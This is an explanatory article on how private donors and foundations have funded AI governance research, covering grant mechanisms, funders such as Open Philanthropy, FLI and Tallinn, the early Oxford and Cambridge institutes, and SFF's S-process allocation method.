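# Philanthropic funding of AI governance research

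## What AI governance research is and how foundations pay for research

AI governance research is the study of the norms, laws, policies and institutions that influence how artificial intelligence (AI) affects society. Political scientists, lawyers, economists, philosophers and computer scientists do this research at universities, think tanks and small charities. Private donors and foundations paid for much of the field's early growth. They had different reasons for funding it and disagreed about which problem the research should solve.

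Definitions of AI governance vary. Luke Muehlhauser, in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, includes every norm, law, process and institution that will affect the social results of AI, and stresses that he does not mean governments alone. Allan Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from what was then an Oxford University group, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines the field more narrowly, as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". By "advanced" he means much more capable, and more dangerous, than the systems of 2018. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. That would cover a biased hiring tool as well as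 a machine that could outwit its makers. A donor who uses Dafoe's definition will probably fund different research from one who uses Reuel's.

Some of the questions are about policy. Muehlhauser asks whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe, or raise it by handing the lead to countries with weaker safety standards. Dafoe asks what international arrangements could keep firms and countries from racing each other to build dangerous systems, and his agenda also covers lost jobs, inequality and surveillance. Other questions are technical. Policymakers have taken up the idea of watermarks, hidden signals in AI-generated content that software can detect, but Reuel and colleagues point out that nobody is sure current watermarks do what those policymakers want. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research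 Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, lists about 400 questions but concedes that many are still one or two steps away from being projects that somebody could carry out. Funders therefore have to pay for work that is not yet fully defined.

Dafoe distinguishes governance research from the neighbouring field of AI safety. Safety research, in his terms, concerns the technical question of how to build AI, while governance research concerns the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. A safety researcher might look for a training method that produces an honest model. A governance researcher might ask who gets to check a company's claim that its model is honest, and what happens to the company if the claim is false.

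Governance research overlaps with safety research in what Reuel and colleagues call technical AI governance, meaning technical analysis and tools that support governance. One of their open problems is how to verify a computer chip's location, an engineering problem whose solution would let an authority enforce a rule. They exclude work that directly improves the safety of AI systems unless it also supports governance, so the classification depends more on purpose than on method. A test of whether a model can help an attacker could count as safety research when the developer uses the result to repair the model, and as governance research when a regulator relies on it.

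### From donor to researcher

Donors usually fund research through a foundation, a charitable body that holds their money and makes grants from it. Large foundations typically employ programme officers to find and judge grants. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is unusual in having no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's account of a conversation with Tuna. It relies on an adviser, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes the adviser's role as "outsourced foundation staff".

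Formally, the adviser recommends a grant and another body awards it. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the awarding bodies as a public charity, a social welfare organisation (a type of American nonprofit with more freedom to lobby), donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors propose where the money goes) and Good Ventures itself. The two roles are less separate than this suggests, because Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grant investigators, and Moskovitz is also on the board.

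A grant for an academic's research normally goes to the university. A new group without charitable status needs a fiscal sponsor, which The George Gund Foundation's *The Role of Fiscal Sponsors* defines, for the United States, as a tax-exempt nonprofit that agrees to provide financial management and oversight for somebody else's project. The project can then seek grants under the sponsor's exemption. According to Good Ventures' grant record, *Centre for the Governance of AI*, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,537,600 over two years, which went through the Centre for Effective Altruism and which GovAI was to spend on research and on training newcomers. When GovAI announced that it had left Oxford University to become a nonprofit, it thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism for acting as its temporary fiscal sponsor.

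A sponsor forwards payments and can also have authority over the organization it sponsors. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* policy, written while the charity Effective Ventures was the sponsor, states that the charity's trustees had authority over GovAI until it became fully independent, although GovAI managed its own daily affairs.

### Kinds of grant

General support is money that the recipient may spend as it sees fit. For example, Good Ventures' *GovAI* (2025) records $2.8 million for GovAI "for general support". A project grant pays for specified work. Open Philanthropy, for instance, funded two reports, published in 2020, on how to gain high assurance in AI systems, meaning well-founded confidence that the systems will behave as intended.

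Researchers tend to prefer general support, but funders are more sparing with it. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, Coefficient Giving sets a higher standard for general support than for projects and expects recipients to plan work similar to what they have already done well. An organisation that wants to change direction should apply for a project grant instead. The freedom that general support offers therefore goes mostly to groups whose next steps the funder can already predict.

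A request for proposals is a funder's public call for applications, with rules on what is eligible. Coefficient Giving's call covered six areas, including law, international governance and the policies of AI companies. It excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". Applicants began with a short expression of interest that should take no more than an hour. The funder then invited promising applicants to write a full proposal, which it expected to take two to six hours, and assigned someone to investigate. A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

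The call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving explained that it wanted its staff to spend more time looking for critical gaps themselves. Open Philanthropy had described the choice behind this move in an overview of its past writing. A "passive" funder reviews other people's ideas, while an "active" one helps set the strategy and finds partners to carry it out. Open Philanthropy saw major advantages in being as passive as possible but still thought some active strategy was necessary.

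Regranting means giving money to an intermediary that chooses the final recipients. For example, EA Funds announced a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team that would choose projects on donors' behalf. Intermediaries are useful partly because big funders find small grants a poor use of staff time. Coefficient Giving said in its call that other funders should ideally cover projects below $200,000 a year.

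Field-building grants are meant to develop a research field's people, institutions and networks as well as its findings. For example, Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot's online courses on AI safety and AI governance. Muehlhauser also counts scholarships, career advice, professional networks and methods of credentialing as field-building. The practice is much older than AI. Open Philanthropy commissioned or wrote case studies of how young fields grew, often with help from philanthropists. The studies cover fields including bioethics, American geriatrics, the conservative legal movement and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them).

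Three more terms describe how a funder judges a grant. A theory of change is the stated chain of causes from the grant to the outcome the funder wants. For example, a report persuades officials, who then write a better rule. Coefficient Giving lists this first among its criteria. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant. If another donor would have paid for the same report, the grant has achieved much less than it seems. Sign uncertainty, which troubles Muehlhauser a good deal, is not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. His question about regulation is an example, because a campaign for stricter rules could achieve its goal and leave the world worse off.

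### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a twenty-first-century philosophical and social movement whose followers try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. They aim to give equal weight to everyone's interests, however distant the person, and many include people not yet born. Donors in this tradition choose a cause before a charity, and prefer causes that are large, neglected by others and open to progress. Open Philanthropy cited importance, neglectedness and tractability when it made AI risk a high priority in 2016. Two years later, Dafoe thought the possible risks were neglected partly because the harm would fall on other countries and later generations. The movement also had personal and institutional ties to AI funders. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that effective altruists follow closely, and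 became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how effective altruism, AI safety and the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects) drew several communities together through career advice, web forums, forecasting, papers and prizes, which helped donors find researchers who shared their reasoning. Most of the older foundations became involved in AI in other ways.

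### The main funders

| Funder | Source of the wealth | Years active in this field | Problem it set out to address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as adviser | Facebook and Asana | A high priority since 2016 | Catastrophic risk from transformative AI |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype and Kazaa | Since 2012 | Existential risk |
| Future of Life Institute | Gifts from Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX) and Vitalik Buterin (Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform) | Grants since 2015 | Extreme risks from powerful technologies |
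| FTX Future Fund | Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange | 2022 | Threats to humanity's long-term future |
| Leverhulme Trust | Lever Brothers, later Unilever | Since 2015 | Near-term and long-term consequences of machine intelligence |
| Hewlett Foundation | Hewlett-Packard | From 2014, through its cyber programme | Shortage of expertise in cyber policy |
| Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Google | Since about 2017 | Technological competition between states, and the benefits and hazards of AI |
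| Ford, MacArthur and Knight foundations; Omidyar Network | Cars, insurance, newspapers and eBay respectively | Since about 2017 | Effects of AI on rights, democracy, workers and communities |

### Three views of the problem and five disputes

These funders hold roughly three views of what the problem with AI is. Good Ventures and Tallinn see the problem as catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. Open Philanthropy calls the kind of AI that could cause such harm transformative AI, by which Muehlhauser means software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution had. Hewlett and the Schmidts represent, in different ways, a security view, in which AI is a matter of cyber defence, military strength and rivalry between states, and the need is for officials and analysts who understand the technology. The established foundations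 speak of public interest AI and are concerned with how AI affects people's rights, work and communities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* mentions separate research communities that study well-documented harms of present systems.

These views overlap more than the disputes between their holders suggest. Dafoe's list of catastrophic dangers includes a great-power war and a surveillance state that nobody can overthrow, so a security analyst and a civil-liberties lawyer could each find their own subject in it. Muehlhauser expects much of the work Open Philanthropy funds to deal with immediate issues. He does not require grantees to care about transformative AI, but their work must have a decent chance of improving how it turns out. Even an excellent study of unfair welfare algorithms would fail that test if it had no bearing on catastrophe, though a public-interest funder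 might want exactly that kind of study.

Funders and their critics have five disputes besides the choice of problem. One is how to fund a field whose questions are still open. Open Philanthropy favours hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes, while strategic philanthropy starts from a defined goal and measures progress towards it. Another is where to house the research. GovAI left Oxford University to become a nonprofit, which it said offered greater flexibility, but a nonprofit has to build for itself things that a university provides.

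Funding for AI governance research is hard to count. Muehlhauser warns that many of Open Philanthropy's grants support a mixture of work by one recipient, so the amount on the grant page can overstate what went to governance. Technical AI governance is also hard to count because two careful people could classify the same project under different fields.

The angriest dispute is over whether the money steered the research. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022) wrote that the movement's ideology was "driving the research agenda" in AI. Funders and researchers were certainly close. Dafoe addressed his agenda to philanthropists, among others, and thanked Tallinn, Muehlhauser and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky for their help with it. But people who already agree also read each other's drafts, so an acknowledgement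 cannot show who influenced whom.

The last dispute is about dependence on a few donors, some of whom hold wealth in AI companies. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025 up to November. Those sums cover all its causes, including global health, so they do not show how much AI governance research still relies on Moskovitz and Tuna.

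## The first institutes: technology donors and British charitable trusts

Private donors funded work on this subject well before Open Philanthropy made AI risk a high priority in 2016. Between 2005 and 2018, two technology entrepreneurs and two British charitable trusts paid for four small institutes, one at Oxford, two at Cambridge and one outside the universities. Only the two institutes that the trusts funded started with AI as a main subject.

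The argument for such gifts is that they can support questions academic funders tend to reject. Research councils and university committees judge proposals by the standards of existing fields, which puts questions that belong to no field at a disadvantage. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history of the Oxford institute, Sandberg (2024) writes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear home discipline. The institute began with none of these. A private donor can fund such work anyway, and if the money lasts for years and carries few restrictions, a few scholars can work out which questions are worth asking before anyone funds the answers on a large scale. After nineteen years, Sandberg concludes that long-term, less restricted funding is worth more than large sums. He benefited from such funding himself, and he concedes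 that his history is not unbiased.

### James Martin and the Future of Humanity Institute

James Martin made his fortune writing, lecturing and consulting about information technology. In 2005 he gave Oxford an endowment for a new school, now the Oxford Martin School, to study the century's largest problems. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* reported that the gift was £60 million, which the university had invested to yield about £3 million a year in perpetuity. Later accounts differ on the amount. Newman's *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* (2010) puts it at $100 million, and Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* puts it at more than £70 million.

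Martin gave for personal reasons. *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School* (Garner, 2005) reports that he had studied physics at Oxford and had given to no other institution. He told Garner that American universities would look for technological solutions, whereas he wanted human ones. He also worried that people with deep but narrow skills were losing the ability to think about big questions, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*.

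A small part of this money went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called his new group the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Ough writes that Bostrom heard about the planned gift from a colleague and made his case to the university's development office. Martin's endowment was permanent, but the School's support for its institutes was not. *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reported that all but one of the institutes had funding for three years, based on project outlines with "clearly defined objectives". FHI's aim does not seem clearly defined, since it said on its first website that it wanted to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects".

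The School's initial grant and its extensions came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, by Sandberg's figures. That is roughly £200,000 a year, or about a fifteenth of the income from Martin's endowment. In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it could not operate on the School's money alone. The European Union funded its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement. The researchers produced the required "deliverables" and tried to protect some time for the questions that interested them more. Sandberg quotes a complaint from the period that the lack of unrestricted funds forced the institute to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work.

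AI became a main subject at FHI only later. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The governance programme that later became GovAI started in 2017, twelve years after Martin's gift. A strict three-year grant would have run out before any of this. Martin's money helped AI governance by keeping a group of generalists employed until the question emerged. It seems wrong to credit this to foresight, since the School had promised only the first three years and the extensions came later.

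### Jaan Tallinn and the Cambridge centre

Tallinn funded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and helped to found it. He, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, written about nine months later. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* describes the centre's focus as the "comparatively new idea" that developing technologies might directly threaten humans with extinction.

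Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* puts Tallinn's initial outlay at close to $200,000. Little of it went on research. The gift served mostly to seek other funding, and it paid for lectures, workshops, public outreach, staff time spent on grant applications and fundraising, and part of the time of an FHI employee who acted as CSER's manager.

The largest early application went to the European Research Council, which funds academic research by competition. The Cambridge founders and FHI proposed a five-year project, "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Bostrom and the economist Partha Dasgupta among its leaders. The proposal got through two rounds and ranked highly, but the council turned it down in the last round, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER funding update*. Matt Wage, who worked in finance and belonged to the effective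 altruist organisation 80,000 Hours, and Victoria Elenowitz, who managed an investment fund in New York, then covered the coming year's costs. Their money also went on events, networks, publicity and fundraising.

Charitable foundations later supported CSER as well. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* and *A Science of Global Risk*, a project whose planned results included academic papers, policy reports and two books. In *Fundraising Success*, CSER also thanked the Isaac Newton Trust, the Blavatnik Family Foundation and the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, among others. AI was one of several dangers covered by this work. CSER's description of *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* lists it with nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and ecological collapse.

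### The Leverhulme and Nuffield grants

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Cambridge had proposed the centre in response to the trust's call for "bold, disruptive thinking", according to *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, had helped develop the proposal. Cambridge would lead the centre, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, and the grant would create about ten postdoctoral posts.

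Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the ten-year term was one of the most important things about the grant, because talented people could now expect lasting careers in the area. Sandberg instead values long-term funding for the freedom to change the research question, which a large grant with fixed deliverables would not give. A young researcher choosing a field may care more about whether it will have jobs in five years.

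The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that mainly funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 with £5 million over five years. It had set up a similar body, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in 1991. The foundation spent six months assembling partners for the new institute, including the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, the trade association for technology companies. The immediate worries were Cambridge Analytica's alleged use of Facebook data and the first death of a pedestrian in a self-driving car crash. Colette Bowe, a Nuffield trustee, argued that public scrutiny often comes only when something has gone wrong, and she wanted the discussion to come earlier.

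The Ada Lovelace Institute was meant to be an independent voice for the public interest. In *Our funders*, it credits its partners and funders with supporting its independence from government, universities and the private sector. One of its founding partners was a trade association, which is odd for a body independent of the private sector, although the £5 million came from the foundation.

### How the donors chose, and what the institutes studied

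Personal conviction clearly mattered more in the two entrepreneurs' giving than in the trusts'. Sandberg recalls that Martin took a special interest in FHI's research and spoke up for it on his visits to Oxford. Tallinn co-founded the centre he funded. These cases fit less well with the other usual contrasts, that individuals give quickly and trusts give through open competition and peer review.

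Tallinn moved fast, but Martin's gift to Oxford grew out of a conversation in Bermuda three years earlier with John Hood, who later became the university's vice-chancellor. The Nuffield Foundation brought its partners together in only six months. The trusts also differed in their methods, as Leverhulme issued a call while Nuffield designed its institute itself. Trusts were not the only funders to use academic review. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), Elon Musk's money helped to pay for a £1 million joint Oxford-Cambridge centre in 2015, through a programme in which academics reviewed nearly 300 applicants.

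The trusts' institutes did have agendas closer to present-day problems, as their early descriptions of their work show.

| Institute | Founding money | What it set out to study | Source for the aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | £1.3 million, 2006 to 2012 | Humanity's long-term prospects, and how technology may change human beings | Sandberg |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | About $200,000 at the start | Threats of extinction from new technologies | University of Cambridge |
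| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | £10 million over ten years | Opportunities and challenges of AI, in the short and the long term | Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | £5 million over five years | How data, algorithms and AI affect society and the groups within it | Nuffield Foundation |

The two Cambridge centres make the most useful comparison, because some of the same people planned both. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the Leverhulme Centre would have a broader remit than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence, citing lethal autonomous weapons as an example of a near-term subject. The planners may have broadened the agenda to suit the trust, or they may equally have thought that Cambridge did not need a second centre with the same remit. The long-term safe development of AI remained at the core of the new centre's work, and Bostrom led its Oxford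 branch. The Ada Lovelace Institute departed further from CSER's agenda. Its launch aims concern the ethics of technologies already in use and do not include superintelligence.

Martin shows that an individual donor can have broad interests. His school was to study climate change, ageing, inequality and epidemics, a broader list than either trust's. The focus on humanity's distant future came from Bostrom, who had persuaded Oxford to spend a little of Martin's money on it.

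### Did the money run out?

One objection to founding gifts is that they depend on one donor's enthusiasm, and that an institute suddenly loses most of its income when they end. The usual reply is that an early gift attracts larger ones.

FHI's record gives some support to both. The Martin School supplied about 60 per cent of its funding between 2005 and 2016, and the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied about 20 per cent each. The School's funding ended in stages. A second grant, for a programme on future technology, brought £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, which may be why the School dates the end of its support to 2012 in *The Future of Humanity Institute* and to 2015 in *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). Amlin paid £0.9 million from 2013 to 2016 for research on the risks of insurers all relying on the same models. Having researchers do this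 work for a sponsor helped FHI avoid a sudden drop in funding. Sandberg considers the work useful but "not a natural fit".

Much larger sums followed *Superintelligence*. The European Research Council, which had turned down the earlier joint proposal, awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under radical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017, and in 2018 Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy promised up to £13.3 million, with £6 million firmly committed at the start. The two Open Philanthropy grants totalled about six times what the School had provided. Martin's money had kept open the institute where Bostrom wrote the book, so Martin deserves some of the credit. How much difference the money made is harder to judge, because a donor already worried about AI might well have paid Bostrom to work somewhere else. FHI closed in 2024 with a large part of the 2018 grant unspent,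 so it did not close for lack of money.

When its European application failed, CSER had no funded research programme and needed two new donors to carry on. A decade later, it still relied on outside gifts to fund its leadership. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* records a $1 million grant that allowed CSER to fund a director for five years from July 2023. However, Tallinn's seed money had paid for people to write grant applications, and CSER's staff went on to help develop the proposal that won £10 million from Leverhulme, around 75 times his initial outlay. Other donors had contributed by then, so this ratio somewhat overstates the effect of his money.

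To attract other donors, Martin later promised Oxford a further $50 million if they matched it. Within a year, Newman reports, 30 donors, including the financier George Soros, had pledged at least $1 million each, and the School could start 19 new projects. Matching certainly brought money to Oxford, but some of those donors would presumably have given to research anyway, at Oxford or elsewhere.

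The trusts offered longer or more easily renewed support, but the institutes still depended on one donor. The Leverhulme Centre opened in 2016, so a ten-year grant would end around 2026, and in 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh already hoped to build longer-lasting funding on top of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's first board was expected to help secure the institute's long-term sustainability, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute*. In May 2024, after the first five years, the Nuffield Foundation was still funding it. Unlike an individual donor, an endowed foundation can keep renewing a grant after the people who first wanted it have left, but its trustees can also change their minds.

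All four institutes lasted long enough to attract more money or complete a substantial first term. An institute that closed when its first gift ran out would have left much less of a record, so these cases probably make founding gifts look safer than they are.

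## The Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn's funds

The gifts that founded the early institutes each went to a single university or organisation. From 2015, some technology donors instead divided their money among dozens of applicants and let others choose the recipients. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, did this with Elon Musk's money. Tallinn, who also helped to found the Cambridge centre and has invested in AI companies, later did the same with his own money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

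The case for delegating grant decisions to several reviewers rests on uncertainty about which research will matter. Open Philanthropy, explaining why it contributed to FLI's first round, wrote that it would be premature to have confident expectations about which research would matter once AI became dangerous. It hoped the round would bring in experts from many backgrounds. A single programme officer will tend to fund people who share their view of the problem, and if that view is wrong, most of the grants will be wrong too. Several reviewers will make different mistakes. Delegation also suits a donor who is busy running a company and cannot read 300 proposals.

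Unlike a panel, however, a programme officer can get to know a group over months, argue with it about its plans and then give it enough money to hire people for years. Panel reviewers mostly judge a written proposal, and small grants take up a lot of applicants' time for each dollar awarded.

### The 2015 round

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a three-day conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. According to its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people attended and Tallinn paid for the whole event. The conference led to a list of research priorities and an open letter on keeping AI beneficial, which more than 8,600 people signed. Musk then promised $10 million because, according to Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015), so many leading AI researchers had agreed that safety was important.

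FLI published a request for proposals on 22 January, offering about $6 million of Musk's money. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes two categories of grant. Project grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, would pay a small team to work on one question for up to three years. Centre grants, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, would establish a research centre on AI policy. The centre would determine which policies were worth studying, what criteria to judge them by (such as whether anyone could verify compliance) and which policies best met those criteria. FLI wanted research too speculative or long-term for ordinary science funders.

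Applicants for project grants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV by 1 March. A panel screened these and invited some applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel ranked them in late June. On 1 July FLI announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million. Nearly 300 applicants had asked for a total of $105 million, so about one in eight succeeded.

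### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy had followed the round closely since Musk's announcement. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. After attending the June panel, it settled on $1,186,000, the amount needed to fund all the proposals the panel judged strongest.

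The extra money also solved an accounting problem. Musk's donation had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects could draw only on the first year's $2 million, so the more of them the panel chose, the more money it would have left over in the later years. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such restriction, and Lempel also helped spread some budgets over a longer period.

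Open Philanthropy cared about the round's reputation as well as its projects. The round was the first formal call for mainstream academics to work on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy worried that talented people would lose interest in the subject if FLI rejected them. That worry seems reasonable, but a grant made partly for that reason is hard to evaluate, since nobody can observe which researchers would have lost interest without it.

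Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff before Open Philanthropy added its money. Six of the eight had gone fairly well in their first year, and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy thought its money had probably made only a small difference to the wider benefits of the round, which would have gone ahead anyway. Lempel believed the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth his time.

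The same review suggests that one member can sway some of a panel's decisions. Amodei joined the panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's impression was that these proposals would not have got through without him. If so, about a ninth of the grants depended on one donor's adviser, although the full panel still had to approve them.

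The small size of the grants also had drawbacks. FLI told finalists that proposals below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this had led some strong applicants to withdraw. Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. Open Philanthropy also became more worried that researchers might relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. This risk seems greater with small grants, which are rarely enough to make researchers change direction.

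### How much went to governance

FLI's annual report lists the amount recommended for each of the 37 grants. These amounts add up to $6.70 million, a little below the report's stated total of $7.1 million. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million. The governance share depends much more on which projects one counts than on which total one uses. Each row in the table adds to the row above.

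| Grants counted as governance | Running total | Share of $6.70 million |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Oxford-Cambridge centre | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Three projects on regulating AI agents, autonomous weapons and the economics of AI | $1,830,210 | 27% |
| Six grants on forecasting, research strategy, a code of ethics, responsible innovation and the future of work | $2,473,190 | 37% |
| One project on AI threats to the financial system | $2,673,190 | 40% |

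FLI had expected to spend about 20 per cent on policy and 15 per cent on law, ethics and economics, so the outcome was close to the plan. It spread its money widely among computer scientists, but most of the governance money, however it is counted, went to the centre. The three clearest policy, law and economics projects outside the centre received only 5 per cent of the total.

The grant went to people the donors already knew. Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute led the centre, Tallinn had co-founded the Cambridge partner, and Musk was one of that partner's advisers. *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015) describes the grant as paying for both policy and technical research, so the table somewhat overstates the money for governance. The centre's early output included a paper on openness in AI development, a draft on lessons from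 the atomic bomb and a technical paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt (Kumar, *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, 2016).

The centre's largest contribution to governance was probably organisational. One of its researchers, Carrick Flynn, worked with Allan Dafoe to set up a research group on the global politics of AI. Kumar describes the Governance of AI Program as the main research programme that grew out of the centre. Jade Leung, a researcher in the programme, told FLI that the team did not yet have policy recommendations robust and concrete enough for the near term.

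Open Philanthropy counted six smaller policy and strategy grants and thought it probably would not have funded them itself, though it had reviewed them only briefly and had low confidence in this judgement. This may suggest that the panel lowered its standards for policy work. A supporter of panels would also hope for some disagreement, because a panel that funded only what Open Philanthropy already liked would have added little.

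### FLI after 2015

FLI had kept $4 million of Musk's pledge for later rounds. In a smaller round in 2018, it gave about $2 million to ten projects on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Dafoe's governance programme received one of the grants.

FLI was still a small organisation. Volunteers had done nearly all its work in 2015, and Open Philanthropy records four general support grants to it between 2017 and 2020, totalling $626,000. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave FLI a holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu with a market value of more than $600 million. That figure, the number of tokens multiplied by the price at the time, probably overstates what FLI could raise by selling them, because selling so large a holding pushes the price down.

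FLI's later policy funding has included prizes as well as research grants. Granted AI, a listing service for grant applicants, describes a competition for designs of global institutions to govern AI, which offered $15,000 for each of the best entries. FLI wanted practical designs, such as treaties or oversight bodies, rather than theoretical analysis. A prize of this size can pay someone to write up an existing idea but can't support a research group.

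FLI has also campaigned in its own name from the start. In the summer of 2015, when it announced the research grants, it also published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By autumn 2026 the campaigning was far more prominent. In its September and October 2026 newsletters, FLI announced a hub for AI litigation and reported on the Pro-Human Assembly, which it held in Washington. Advocacy may well achieve more than another round of papers, but it makes FLI a less neutral funder. A researcher whose findings might count against one of its campaigns could reasonably wonder how an application would fare, even with outside reviewers.

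### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises rounds in which several people advise Tallinn on his giving, but it does not make grants itself. Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and Tallinn developed its method, the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Each evaluator, whom SFF calls a recommender, states how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant, rather than voting on applicants or scoring them out of ten. These statements form what economists call a marginal utility function. It usually slopes downwards, because the first $100,000 may keep a group running while the fifth may only pay for a better office.

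Tallinn fills in similar schedules for the recommenders, stating how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. The software then simulates spending a budget in small steps. At each step it picks the recommender to whom Tallinn most wants to defer, and gives the next dollar to the applicant where that recommender thinks it will do the most good, given what the applicant has already received. The recommenders discuss the results, revise their numbers and run the simulation again.

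A simplified example shows how this differs from taking an average. Suppose recommenders A and B have $400,000 to divide among three applicants, in steps of $100,000. The table gives the value each recommender assigns to each applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
| Think tank | 10, 7, 6 | 9, 3, 2 |
| Law clinic | 8, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
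| Training course | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 4, 2 |

If the funder trusts A and B equally, they take turns allocating $100,000. A goes first and funds the think tank, which A values at 10. B also likes the think tank but values its next $100,000 at only 3, so B funds the course, valued at 7. A then funds the law clinic (8) rather than giving more to the think tank (7). B gives the last $100,000 to the course, at a value of 4. The think tank and the clinic end up with $100,000 each and the course with $200,000, although A thinks the course is worthless.

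Averaging the two sets of numbers before spending anything would give the think tank $300,000, the clinic $100,000 and the course nothing. The S-process therefore favours applicants with one enthusiastic supporter over applicants everybody quite likes. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who describes the process from the inside, also says that a project one evaluator really likes will get money even if the others dislike it, unless they can change that evaluator's mind.

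The result also depends on how much the funder trusts each recommender. If the funder trusts A more and gives A the last turn instead of B, that $100,000 goes to the think tank, and the course ends up with half as much money.

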